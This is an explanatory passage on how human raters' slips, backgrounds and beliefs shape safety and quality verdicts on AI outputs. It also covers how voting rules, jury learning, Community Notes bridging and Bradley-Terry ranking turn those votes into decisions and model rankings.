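The corrected figures also depend on how well the researchers estimate the slips. Many data sets have no repeat items, so for those they estimate p with a technique from film recommendation. They predict each person's answers from the answers of people with similar patterns and count the remaining errors as slips. On the toxicity data, where both methods were possible, the average p was 0.122 from repeat items and 0.163 from the substitute. Switching to the substitute raised the imaginary system's recall from 49% to 62%. The credibility figures rely entirely on the substitute and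 come from only 50 articles and 26 raters, so the 62.6% is a rough estimate.

The researchers checked the method on 577 comments that at least one person had judged three or more times, taking each person's most frequent answer as their primary label. The correction moved accuracy 27% of the way from the raw-vote score to the score calculated from those labels, and ROC AUC 36% of the way, leaving most of the error in place. The method treats a person who is torn between two answers as firmly holding one of them, and it assumes that the raters resemble the people affected by the system's decisions.

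## How much does the verdict depend on who is asked?

Even a large and careful panel may judge differently from the people who will use the system. To find out how much this matters, researchers have collected many verdicts on the same items and recorded each rater's age, gender, ethnicity, country or beliefs.

### One chatbot reply, 104 raters

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. In its most thoroughly rated part, 123 Americans each judged all 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. The researchers counted a rater's verdict as "unsafe" if any answer was yes.

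The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Such checks could exclude more of one group than of others. Here they removed 17% to 21% of the raters in each of the Black, white, Asian and multiracial groups, but none of the 22 Latino raters.

In one conversation, a person said they were going to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when they got back. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 61 of 104 raters called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. An all-white panel would probably have passed it. With groups this small, the 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points, and the researchers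 chose this conversation because it illustrated a difference.

The crowd's majority verdict also disagreed with the label from the company's own safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In most of these cases (30% of all conversations), the expert had said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe". The experts write the rating guidelines, so some of the disagreement may reflect a difference between company policy and public opinion.

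### Which traits matter, and by how much

A much larger data set, often called the Stanford toxicity data, has fewer verdicts per item but far more raters. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) paid 17,280 Americans to judge 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Each person rated 20 comments, and each comment received five ratings. The researchers estimated how much each of a rater's traits changed the odds that the rater would call a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant.

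Odds ratios are easy to misread, so the last column below converts them into percentages, assuming that the comparison group flags 30% of comments.

| Raters | Compared with | Odds ratio | Would flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important to them | Religion not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Have been a target of toxic content | Have not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parents | Not parents | 1.33 | 36% |
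| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Have seen others targeted | Have not | 0.78 | 25% |

Verdicts did not differ significantly between men and women, or between conservatives and liberals. Being a target of abuse and being a bystander to it had opposite effects on the verdict. Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets sympathise with other victims, while bystanders grow used to abuse, but the survey can't test either explanation.

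For images, the best evidence comes from DIVE, a dataset presented in *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025). It contains ratings of pictures that image generators made from 1,000 prompts. The 637 raters were recruited in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. The chance that a woman would give a picture a higher harm score than a man was 55%, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 57% for Black raters compared with white raters, and only 50.3% for the youngest compared with the oldest.

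The gaps narrowed to 52% for gender and 53% for ethnicity when raters predicted how harmful other people would find the picture. A developer may therefore get more agreement by asking "Would people find this harmful?" than by asking "Do you find this harmful?", partly because raters are setting their own reactions aside.

These differences are probably smaller on ordinary outputs, because a rater's background has less effect when almost everyone agrees. Kumar and colleagues deliberately included more comments of the kind that had divided raters in a pilot, and Rastogi and colleagues favoured pictures on which trained safety raters had disagreed.

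*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of sexism in tweets, shows that a rater's trait can have a large effect on some items and a small one overall. Black raters had 5.5 times the odds of white raters of calling a tweet sexist, yet 92% of the variance in the labels came from the tweets themselves. At those odds, 85% of Black raters would flag a tweet that half of white raters would flag, but only 5% would flag a tweet that 1% of white raters would flag. Neither gender nor age made a significant difference.

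### Beliefs and the content of the item

The lack of a political difference in the Stanford data may be misleading. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their own beliefs. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five contained harmless swearing, and five were in African American English, a group of dialects that people and software often mistake for abuse.

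Conservatives rated the prejudiced posts as less racist than liberals did (a correlation of −0.44) but found the swearing more offensive (0.17). In a mixed collection of comments, these effects could largely cancel out. A developer looking only at the average score might conclude that politics made no difference, even though liberals and conservatives objected to different comments.

Raters' beliefs about race predicted their ratings better than their own race did. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the prejudiced posts as less racist (r = −0.57), which corresponds to about a third of the variance in their average ratings. Black and white raters found those posts similarly offensive, with average scores of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly for the posts in African American English.

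The link with racist beliefs is partly circular. The scale measures denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts claimed that racism against Black people "isn't that big of a deal". People who agree with a statement are unlikely to call it racist. But the researchers found the same pattern in a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, so the link doesn't depend only on the few posts in the first study.

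The content matters for other groups as well. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared pools of raters recruited for their identity with control pools. Many of the comments that the pools rated differently were political.

### Combinations of traits

A young Black woman may judge differently from what one would expect by adding up the separate effects of age, ethnicity and gender. Rastogi and colleagues tested for this by dividing the agreement within a group by its members' agreement with everyone else. A result above 1 means the group has a somewhat distinct view.

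Black raters scored 1.12 overall, but this hides differences by age. The youngest scored 1.39 and those aged 28 to 43 scored 1.30, while those aged 44 and over scored 1.06, which was not significantly different from 1. However, of the 15 combinations of age and ethnicity, only these two younger groups remained significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

Homan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they combined the 350 DICES conversations with 990 others, some of whose raters lived in India. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but the combination did. South Asian women were less likely than white raters to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women had 53.5% lower odds than white men of calling one unsafe. Only 24 East Asian raters of any gender took part, so the 53.5% figure is uncertain. Homan and colleagues also report the effect of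 age inconsistently, writing in one place that older raters gave fewer "safe" verdicts and in another that they gave fewer "unsafe" ones.

Combinations of rater traits explained little additional variance overall. In Homan and colleagues' model, the raters' traits and the phase of data collection accounted for 28.1% of the variance. Allowing traits to combine raised this to 29.7%, but the total explained, including differences between individual raters and conversations, stayed at 60.4%. A combination of traits can therefore matter a good deal to a particular group while explaining little of why raters in general disagree.

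### Raters in 21 countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of how offensive 4,554 English comments were from 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. At least three people from each region rated every comment. Some comments divided the regions evenly. For example, most raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found a complaint about transgender athletes offensive, but most in Western Europe, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian and Chinese cultural regions did not. A developer who recruited raters in only one region would have got a clear answer, with no sign that it would differ in other regions.

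Davani, Díaz and colleagues had already analysed the same raters in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023). On a scale from 0 to 4, average offensiveness ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the Chinese cultural region to 1.19 in the Arab countries, and 25 of the 28 pairs of regions differed significantly. Giving half the raters a definition of "extremely offensive" narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

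Language complicates the comparison. All the raters reported good English, but many were not native speakers. Yet raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they didn't understand a comment 6% of the time, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese cultural region. Native speakers are unlikely to have understood less, so raters elsewhere may have been more reluctant to admit confusion, in which case some of their verdicts were guesses. People who speak fluent English and take online surveys may also differ from most people in their countries.

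### From groups to individuals

The differences between regions were statistically significant, but region explained only 0.7% of the variance in the ratings and country another 2.9%. Differences between individuals explained 39.5%. With thousands of raters, a statistical test can detect a small difference between averages even when the people within each region vary widely.

Whether individual differences or region matters more depends on the size of the panel. The ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 points. If individual differences account for 39.5% of the variance, the average strictness of five randomly chosen raters will typically be off by about 0.37 points, nearly as much as the largest gap between regions. With 100 raters, the typical error falls to about 0.08 points, but a larger panel doesn't correct the bias from recruiting everyone in the wrong place.

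Inferring a person's view from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy. In the lynching example, 30% of Black raters did not call the reply unsafe, so a developer who expected every Black rater to object would often be wrong. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether group membership helps predict how individuals judge toxic comments. Adding components for demographic groups to a model that already learned each rater's habits did not significantly improve its predictions. The winners of the 2025 competition described in the previous section also gained far more from a rater's earlier answers than from age or gender.

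Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, explain why some earlier studies may have found stronger effects of rater traits. Suppose one unusually strict woman rates 50 comments. An analysis that treats her ratings as 50 independent verdicts will make women in general look strict. Maurer and colleagues avoided this by estimating each rater's overall strictness along with the effects of the rater's traits and the wording of the item. In the two data sets they analysed in full, one on offensive language and one on hate speech, no trait had a clear effect on its own. Most of the clear effects came from features of the text, such as the number of hateful words.

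Some traits still mattered in combination with the text. In the offensive-language data, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'. Maurer and colleagues' method also shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, and only 262 raters remained in that data set after cleaning. Their result is good evidence that traits are a poor substitute for knowing the rater, but it doesn't show that every group has the same average opinion.

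Measuring beliefs directly doesn't solve the problem either. Davani and colleagues had their raters complete a questionnaire on moral values. Someone who scored a full point above their country's average on concern about harm to others rated comments only 0.14 points more offensive. (The dependence between one rater's verdicts also affects how many raters an evaluation needs, which Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, calculate from three of these data sets and a later section discusses.)

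### Choosing a model for other people

Small differences between groups can still change a decision when two options are close. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries rate replies from 21 language models across 8,011 conversations. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers asked them to include some that were controversial or related to their values. Each participant also completed a survey, which links their ratings to a detailed profile. *PRISM-X* (2026) has since used these profiles to study models tuned to individual users.

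The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell four places among Americans, another fell seven among people in Asia, and a third rose seven among people in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, since even random samples of 100 participants often disagreed about which model was best. The topics also differed, and a model that did well on controversial subjects could do badly on everyday ones.

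Kirk and colleagues simulated a small panel choosing one model for everybody. They drew panels from the British and American participants and checked how much the rest of the population liked each panel's favourite. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. In the American data, panels of 100 men made worse choices for the population than mixed panels of the same size.

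Panels of 100 white Americans did slightly better than mixed panels for the population as a whole, but worse for non-white people. A developer who checked only the average would have preferred the all-white panel. No model would have pleased everyone. Participants chose even the most popular model only 45% of the time when they compared it with three others.

### Who works on the platforms

A panel can include only people who are on the platform and want the job. Published figures usually describe the participants in one study, not the platform's whole workforce. Hu and Strout's *Exploring Stereotypes and Biased Data with the Crowd* (2018) reports 174 responses to a survey that paid 5 cents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which has since closed. About 75% of respondents lived in the United States, 73% were white and 68% were women. Hu and Strout had expected more people from India, because an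 earlier survey had found more Indian workers than American ones. Kumar and colleagues' American raters were more evenly divided by gender, but 40% were aged 25 to 34 and only 3% were 65 or over. Liberals outnumbered conservatives, 40% to 27%.

Kirk and colleagues found that Prolific workers outside Britain and the United States were mostly in Europe and North America. They set up 33 separate studies, with a quota for each country, to stop those regions from filling most of the places. Their sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English. In late 2023, 84% of the participants had already used a language model, directly or within another product. They may be more forgiving of a chatbot's habits than first-time users.

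Older people are hard to recruit almost everywhere. The D3CODE researchers wanted at least 15% of raters in each region to be 50 or older, but reached only 13% in Latin America and 10% in Sub-Saharan Africa.

### Composing a panel

The cheapest panel is a convenience sample of whoever accepts the job first. This is often good enough for counting chairs in a picture. But for a question such as whether a reply is offensive, the mix of opinions depends on chance and on the time of day the developer posts the task.

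With quotas, the developer recruits until each group has a set number of raters. The right numbers depend on the purpose. DICES and DIVE aimed for groups of equal size because their designers wanted to compare groups, and a proportional sample would have contained too few people from the smaller ones. But the overall average from an equal-sized design doesn't represent the population. For an average that does, the quotas should match the population's proportions. Kirk and colleagues set quotas this way for two samples of 300 people in Britain and the United States, matching age, gender and ethnicity to census figures, although some differences remained.

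Quotas control how many people come from each group but not which ones. A stratified random sample also divides the population into groups, but it draws people at random from each. This requires a list of the population, and a platform has a list only of its own members. A panel described as "census-representative" may therefore match the country on age and gender but differ from it in education, politics or familiarity with AI.

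If the panel's proportions are wrong, the developer can correct for them by reweighting. Suppose 60% of a system's users are under 50 and 40% are 50 or over, but a panel of 100 has 90 younger raters and ten older ones. If 27 of the younger raters (30%) and six of the older ones (60%) call a reply offensive, the raw result is 33%. Weighting each group by its share of the users gives 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 60%, or 42%.

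The correction makes the result less precise. Each older rater now has a weight of 0.4 / 0.1, or 4, while each younger rater has a weight of 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. If one older rater changes their mind, the result moves by four percentage points. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted panel divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. The result here is 100² / (90 × 0.67² + 10 × 4²), or 50, so the panel is only about as informative as 50 balanced raters. The margin of error is about 13 points, compared with 9 for a panel of 60 younger and 40 older raters. Weighting by more traits reduces precision further, because some combinations of traits may contain one person or nobody.

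Reweighting also assumes that the ten older raters judge as other older users would. If they are on the platform because they are unusually comfortable with technology, giving them four times the weight corrects the panel's age mix but amplifies the effect of that difference. The developer can also choose weights that don't match the population, for example to give a small group more say about content that targets it. The next section discusses such rules. Whatever the weights, recruiting 30 more older raters in place of 30 younger ones would give a more precise answer at roughly the same cost, if the platform has that many.

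## How can a panel decide when its members reasonably disagree?

Weighting a panel to match a system's users is one way to decide whose views count, but other ways can reverse the verdict. Suppose 100 raters judge a chatbot's reply, and the developer rejects any reply with an "unsafe" score of 30% or more. Eighty raters belong to group A, where 10% call the reply unsafe, and 20 belong to group B, where 70% do.

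| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count every rater equally | (8 + 14) / 100 = 22% | Pass |
| Count both groups equally | (10% + 70%) / 2 = 40% | Reject |
| Reject if a majority of any group says "unsafe" | 70% of group B | Reject |
| Reject only if a majority of every group says "unsafe" | 10% of group A | Pass |

Every row uses the same verdicts, and the raters may have made no mistakes. If group B has a weight of w, the score is 10% + 60% × w, which reaches 30% when w is one third. The developer therefore has to decide whether group B's weight should be more or less than one third.

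Counting every rater equally is easy to defend when the panel resembles the users and the reply affects them all similarly. But a small group can then be outvoted every time, even on replies about its own members. Counting groups equally prevents this by giving each member of group B four times the weight of a member of group A. The result then depends on how the developer defines the groups. If the developer splits group A into three age bands with identical views, the average over the four groups is 25% and the reply passes.

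A rule that lets any group's majority reject a reply protects small groups best, but it raises false alarms when each group has only a few raters. Suppose 22% of people in every group would call a reply unsafe, and the panel has ten groups of five raters. Each group has a 7% chance of producing an "unsafe" majority by luck, so at least one of the ten will produce one 54% of the time.

### Choosing a jury

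*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to set openly how much weight each group gets. The developer specifies a jury, such as six members of group A and six of group B, and software predicts how each juror would judge a new item. The developer can also change the jury to suit the subject, for example by adding women when a comment is about women.

As in film recommendation, a model combines an embedding of the comment with what it has learned about each rater and their groups. The researchers trained it on the Stanford toxicity data, where raters scored comments from 0 to 4. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody, had an average error of 0.90 points in predicting individual raters' scores. Adding the raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and also adding their individual habits reduced it to 0.61. More than two-thirds of the improvement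 came from modelling individual habits, which fits the evidence in the previous section that group membership is a weak guide to an individual's judgement.

To reach a verdict, the software fills the seats at random with raters who match the description, averages their predicted scores, repeats this for 100 juries and takes the median. In the two-group example, the median jury of six and six has five "unsafe" votes out of twelve, or 42%, so the reply fails the 30% test. About 13% of such juries would have three or fewer "unsafe" votes and pass it. Taking the median stops the verdict from depending on which jurors are drawn, though it can't correct an error that affects most of the predictions. The developer must still choose a threshold, and under a simple majority vote the same median jury would pass the reply.

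Sixteen moderators of online communities each designed a jury of twelve. Their juries had 2.9 times the original data's share of non-white jurors and 31.5 times its share of non-binary jurors. The juries changed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Two random raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose classification changed, and 37.2% of the time about the rest.

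The choice of jurors doesn't account for all of the 13.6%, because the comparison also changed the model. When the researchers predicted the average score of ten real raters, with the panel unchanged, the jury model was off by 0.27 points and the standard classifier by 0.41, so the two would have disagreed about some borderline comments even with the same panel. Running the jury model with the data set's original mix of raters would separate the two effects.

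A developer could also try different juries until one gives a convenient answer. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition, and their software can find the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict. Even with a published jury, each vote is a prediction about someone who never saw the comment and can't explain the vote. Some combinations of traits are too rare to fill the seats, so the researchers had to drop about 4% of the moderators' juror descriptions.

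### Rewarding agreement across camps

Jury learning requires somebody to name the groups. Bridging instead infers groups from raters' past verdicts, and favours items that people in opposing groups rate well. The best-known example is Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

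Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the project's original name, give the formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean is μ, and the rater intercept iᵤ measures how lenient a rater is. The rater factor fᵤ places the rater on a scale of viewpoints, and the note factor fₙ measures how strongly the note appeals to one end of that scale. The note's score is the note intercept iₙ, the helpfulness that remains after accounting for leniency and viewpoint. The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without any data on raters' politics.

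In group A, 90% of raters find the chatbot reply acceptable, compared with 30% in group B. Suppose members of group A have a factor of +1 and members of group B a factor of −1, everyone is equally lenient, and the overall mean is 0.5. An intercept of 0.1 and an item factor of 0.3 then fit exactly, because 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.9 and 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.3. If 90% of both groups had accepted the reply, its factor would be 0 and its intercept 0.4. In 2022, a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear. A note at −0.08 or below counted as not helpful, and anything in between had the status "needs more ratings".

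In this simplified case, bridging gives the same result as counting the groups equally, since 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, the midpoint between 90% and 30%. Extra supporters from group A would not raise the score. The real procedure also penalises large values, and in 2022 the penalty was five times as heavy on intercepts as on factors. As a result, it attributes support to viewpoint where possible and keeps a note's score close to zero until enough ratings arrive.

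Bridging can detect only camps that disagree repeatedly. If groups A and B usually agree and differ only about this one reply, their members will have similar factors and the larger group will dominate again. The developer also has to decide what happens when the camps disagree. The reply in the example stays blocked if releasing it requires agreement across camps, but users will see it if rejecting it does.

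An earlier version of Community Notes required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". Wojcik and colleagues compared this rule with the bridging algorithm in a survey of Twitter users. People who saw notes chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Republicans in particular found the bridging notes more helpful. The researchers also used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to overstate the winner's effect. In a second survey, with new notes, the reduction for bridging notes was 26%.

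The 2022 algorithm also excluded some raters. It calculated a provisional result for each note, then removed raters who had matched those results less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written poorly rated notes. These filters removed about half of all raters and ratings. They excluded careless and hostile raters, but also anyone who persistently dissented for good reasons.

The demand for agreement can block accurate notes too. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes a false rumour that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press and the state's governor disputed it, and people and AI systems submitted notes, but none got through the rating process. Whether the count was rigged has a right answer, but bridging measures whether opposing camps find a correction helpful rather than whether it is accurate.

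### People rating AI-written notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that language models write notes alongside people, but that only people rate the notes. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025, and volunteers have since acted as a large-scale test oracle for AI output.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the project at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of helpful notes per day had risen by 86% by September 2026. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using only 22% of the ratings. It needs fewer ratings partly because a program uses early ratings to identify and delete notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings.

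Three other groups have compared AI-written and human-written notes. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) covers the first seven months. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, used data from February to May 2026.

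| Comparison | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| De and colleagues | 14.1% | 9.0% |

The middle row differs partly because AI writers started late. X offered them a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The human notes collected a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes, and the algorithm keeps the scores of notes with few ratings low. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18 for the human notes.

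They also report that left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all gave AI notes better ratings. After allowing for differences between individual notes and raters, the advantage was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The result for right-leaning raters matters most for a system that rewards agreement across camps.

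Most notes of either kind never get a final verdict. In *Briefing* (2026), DiResta and two co-authors report that 88% have the status "needs more ratings". The name is misleading because the status also covers notes on which raters have failed to agree. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of these notes had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for being rated helpful. The other 46% had ten or more but no consensus. More raters would help the first group, but might only confirm the disagreement about the second.

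Since February 2026, X has also let volunteers suggest changes to notes drafted by an AI. De and colleagues found that the revisions improved the notes, but only 1.8% were rated helpful, and the typical note attracted five raters. The AI adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement. This may keep the notes neutral, but it means that software determines which objections are treated as opinion.

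Volunteers still decide which notes appear, but X now writes most of the notes that do. *Briefing*, by DiResta et al., reports that in September 2026 six accounts run by X wrote more than 90% of the AI notes and 55% of all notes rated helpful. X also trains its AI writer on past ratings, so the writer learns to produce notes that raters approve, whether or not approval tracks accuracy.

### When there are three options

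A pass-or-fail vote has two options. With three or more, majority votes can contradict one another even if everyone has equal weight. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. Here the voters are raters, and the options are three chatbot replies, P, Q and R.

| Raters | First choice | Second | Third |
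|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | P | Q | R |
| 4 | P | R | Q |
| 9 | Q | R | P |
| 4 | R | P | Q |
| 2 | R | Q | P |

The raters prefer reply P to reply Q by 12 to 11, Q to R by 13 to 10, and R to P by 15 to 8. Whichever reply the developer picks, most raters would rather have one of the others. Each rater's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the developer combines the rankings.

Three well-known voting rules choose three different winners:

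- The Borda count gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second. R wins with 25 points, ahead of Q with 24 and P with 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates R, which has the fewest first places. P then beats Q by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, P's win over Q. That leaves Q above R and R above P, so Q wins.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when a group ranks three or more options, only a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails, can meet three conditions. The rule must turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must agree. The group's order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

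The Borda count breaks the independence condition. P comes last, but removing it changes the winner from R to Q, which then beats R by 13 to 10. A developer could therefore change the result by adding or removing a reply that had no chance of winning. Anyone who reports a Borda winner should say which other replies were compared and why they were included.

Arrow's theorem still allows fair group decisions. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion, that a rule should be allowed to break the independence condition, which leaves many reasonable rules to choose from. The theorem doesn't apply to two options, where majority vote meets all the conditions, so it has no bearing on the pass-or-fail dispute between groups A and B, which is about how much weight each group should have. It also doesn't cover numerical scores. A developer can average those without creating a cycle, but must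 then assume that one rater's 4 means the same as another's.

### Borda counts in preference training

Many developers use a voting rule without deliberately choosing one. To train a chatbot, they often collect pairwise comparisons of its replies and fit a reward model to them. The reward model gives each reply a single score, and a reply with a higher score is more likely to win a comparison (this is the Bradley-Terry model, which the next section explains). The developers then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores.

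Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways the data doesn't record, such as income or values, this procedure's scores rank replies by Borda count, which is each reply's average chance of beating another. The result assumes that every pair of replies is equally likely to be compared and that there is enough data. It holds because the fitted scores must reproduce each reply's overall win rate, so a reply that wins more often on average gets a higher score.

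In the 23-rater example, R wins 54% of its comparisons, Q wins 52% and P wins 43%. The reward model would rank R first, although a majority prefers Q to R. Its scores also couldn't show that the majorities form a cycle, because single scores can only produce a ranking without cycles.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the students come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose the 80% from high-income families each gain 1 point when the chatbot leaves the grant out, and the other 20% each lose 10 points. Students lose 1.2 points on average, but the comparisons favour leaving the grant out by 80 to 20.

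Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Nine of the 23 raters rank the replies Q, R, P. If two of them pretend to prefer P to R, R drops to 23 points and their favourite, Q, wins with 24. If all nine do so, P, the reply they like least, wins with 29. Paid raters may seldom care enough to do this, but volunteers judging political answers might.

The researchers propose estimating a range of likely scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range indicates to the developer that raters disagree. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Penalising replies with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful answers to requests designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

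### Using voting theory to train AI

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose such rules deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences. They apply it to the whole process, including who gives feedback and in what form. A developer could select raters the way organisers select a citizens' assembly, or let the people affected elect representatives. The researchers expect this to make systems fairer and easier to accept, and to improve answers to factual questions by drawing on more people's knowledge.

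Voting theory is harder to apply to a chatbot than to an election, because an election has a short list of candidates and a chatbot can produce an almost unlimited number of replies. Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig raised this objection in 2024, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), and added that the model changes while developers are still collecting votes. Voting theory can determine which of three replies should win, but the developer needs a model that generalises to replies nobody has voted on. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) accepts that voting theory exposes real failures in current training methods, but argues that the classical theory alone misses distinctive features of the problem.

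Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what the options are. Their proposal is most convincing where the options are few and fixed, as when a panel chooses between three written policies for handling medical questions. Even there, the theory can only show which properties each rule has. In the two-group example, it can explain why weighting groups equally and weighting people equally give different results, but someone still has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

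### Publishing the votes instead of a verdict

A developer can also publish the vote distribution instead of naming a winner. In the example, the developer would report that 22% of the panel called the reply unsafe. However, that figure comes from counting every rater equally, and it would be 40% if the panel had contained 50 people from each group. Gordon and colleagues object that a distribution alone shows how many people disagree but not who they are or why.

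Reporting 10% for group A and 70% for group B answers part of that objection and lets readers apply their own weights. Both figures need margins of error, which are about 7 percentage points for the 80 raters in group A and 20 points for the 20 raters in group B. People in very small groups may also need protection from being identified.

A chatbot can reflect disagreement in its answers as well. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that one reply could list a few answers that together represent what people want, or that the answer to a controversial question could vary between conversations. Listing several answers suits a question about politics or taste. Varying them at random is harder to defend when the dispute is about safety, because some users would receive a reply that most of group B considers unsafe.

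A developer who publishes a test of a chatbot can report the votes by group and leave the threshold to the reader. A live system has to either send the reply or withhold it, so its developer needs a rule for turning votes into a decision. If the developer publishes that rule along with the votes, outsiders can work out which decisions would change under a different rule.

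## How do crowd votes become a ranking of AI models?

The best-known public ranking of AI models comes from Arena, a website where volunteers supply the questions and the votes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, then renamed it LMArena and later Arena. AI developers use the results to evaluate and design new models, so how Arena counts votes also affects people who have never visited the site.

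### A blind battle

A visitor types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site reveals the names only after the vote, which stops people from rewarding a company they already like.

Most of the paid studies described so far showed each item to several raters. In Arena, nearly every battle has its own prompt and a single voter, so researchers can't take a majority vote on an item or measure how much voters agree about it. A careless vote does little harm only because there are thousands of other votes.

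Arena ranks AI models with a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which accounts for the strength of each AI model's opponents. The simplest ranking would use the share of battles each AI model won, but one that mostly met weak opponents would then look better than an equally good one that met strong opponents.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The model gives each competitor a single score, R. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

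P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

| A's lead over B | A's expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 10 points | 51% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. Leads add up, so the rating model can also predict battles that never took place. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should lead C by about 141 points and win 69% of their battles.

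To fit the Bradley-Terry model, software searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With those scores, the predicted number of wins for each AI model equals its actual number. Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system, which updates the scores after every game, so the results depend on the order of the games. The Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once, though people still often call the results Elo scores.

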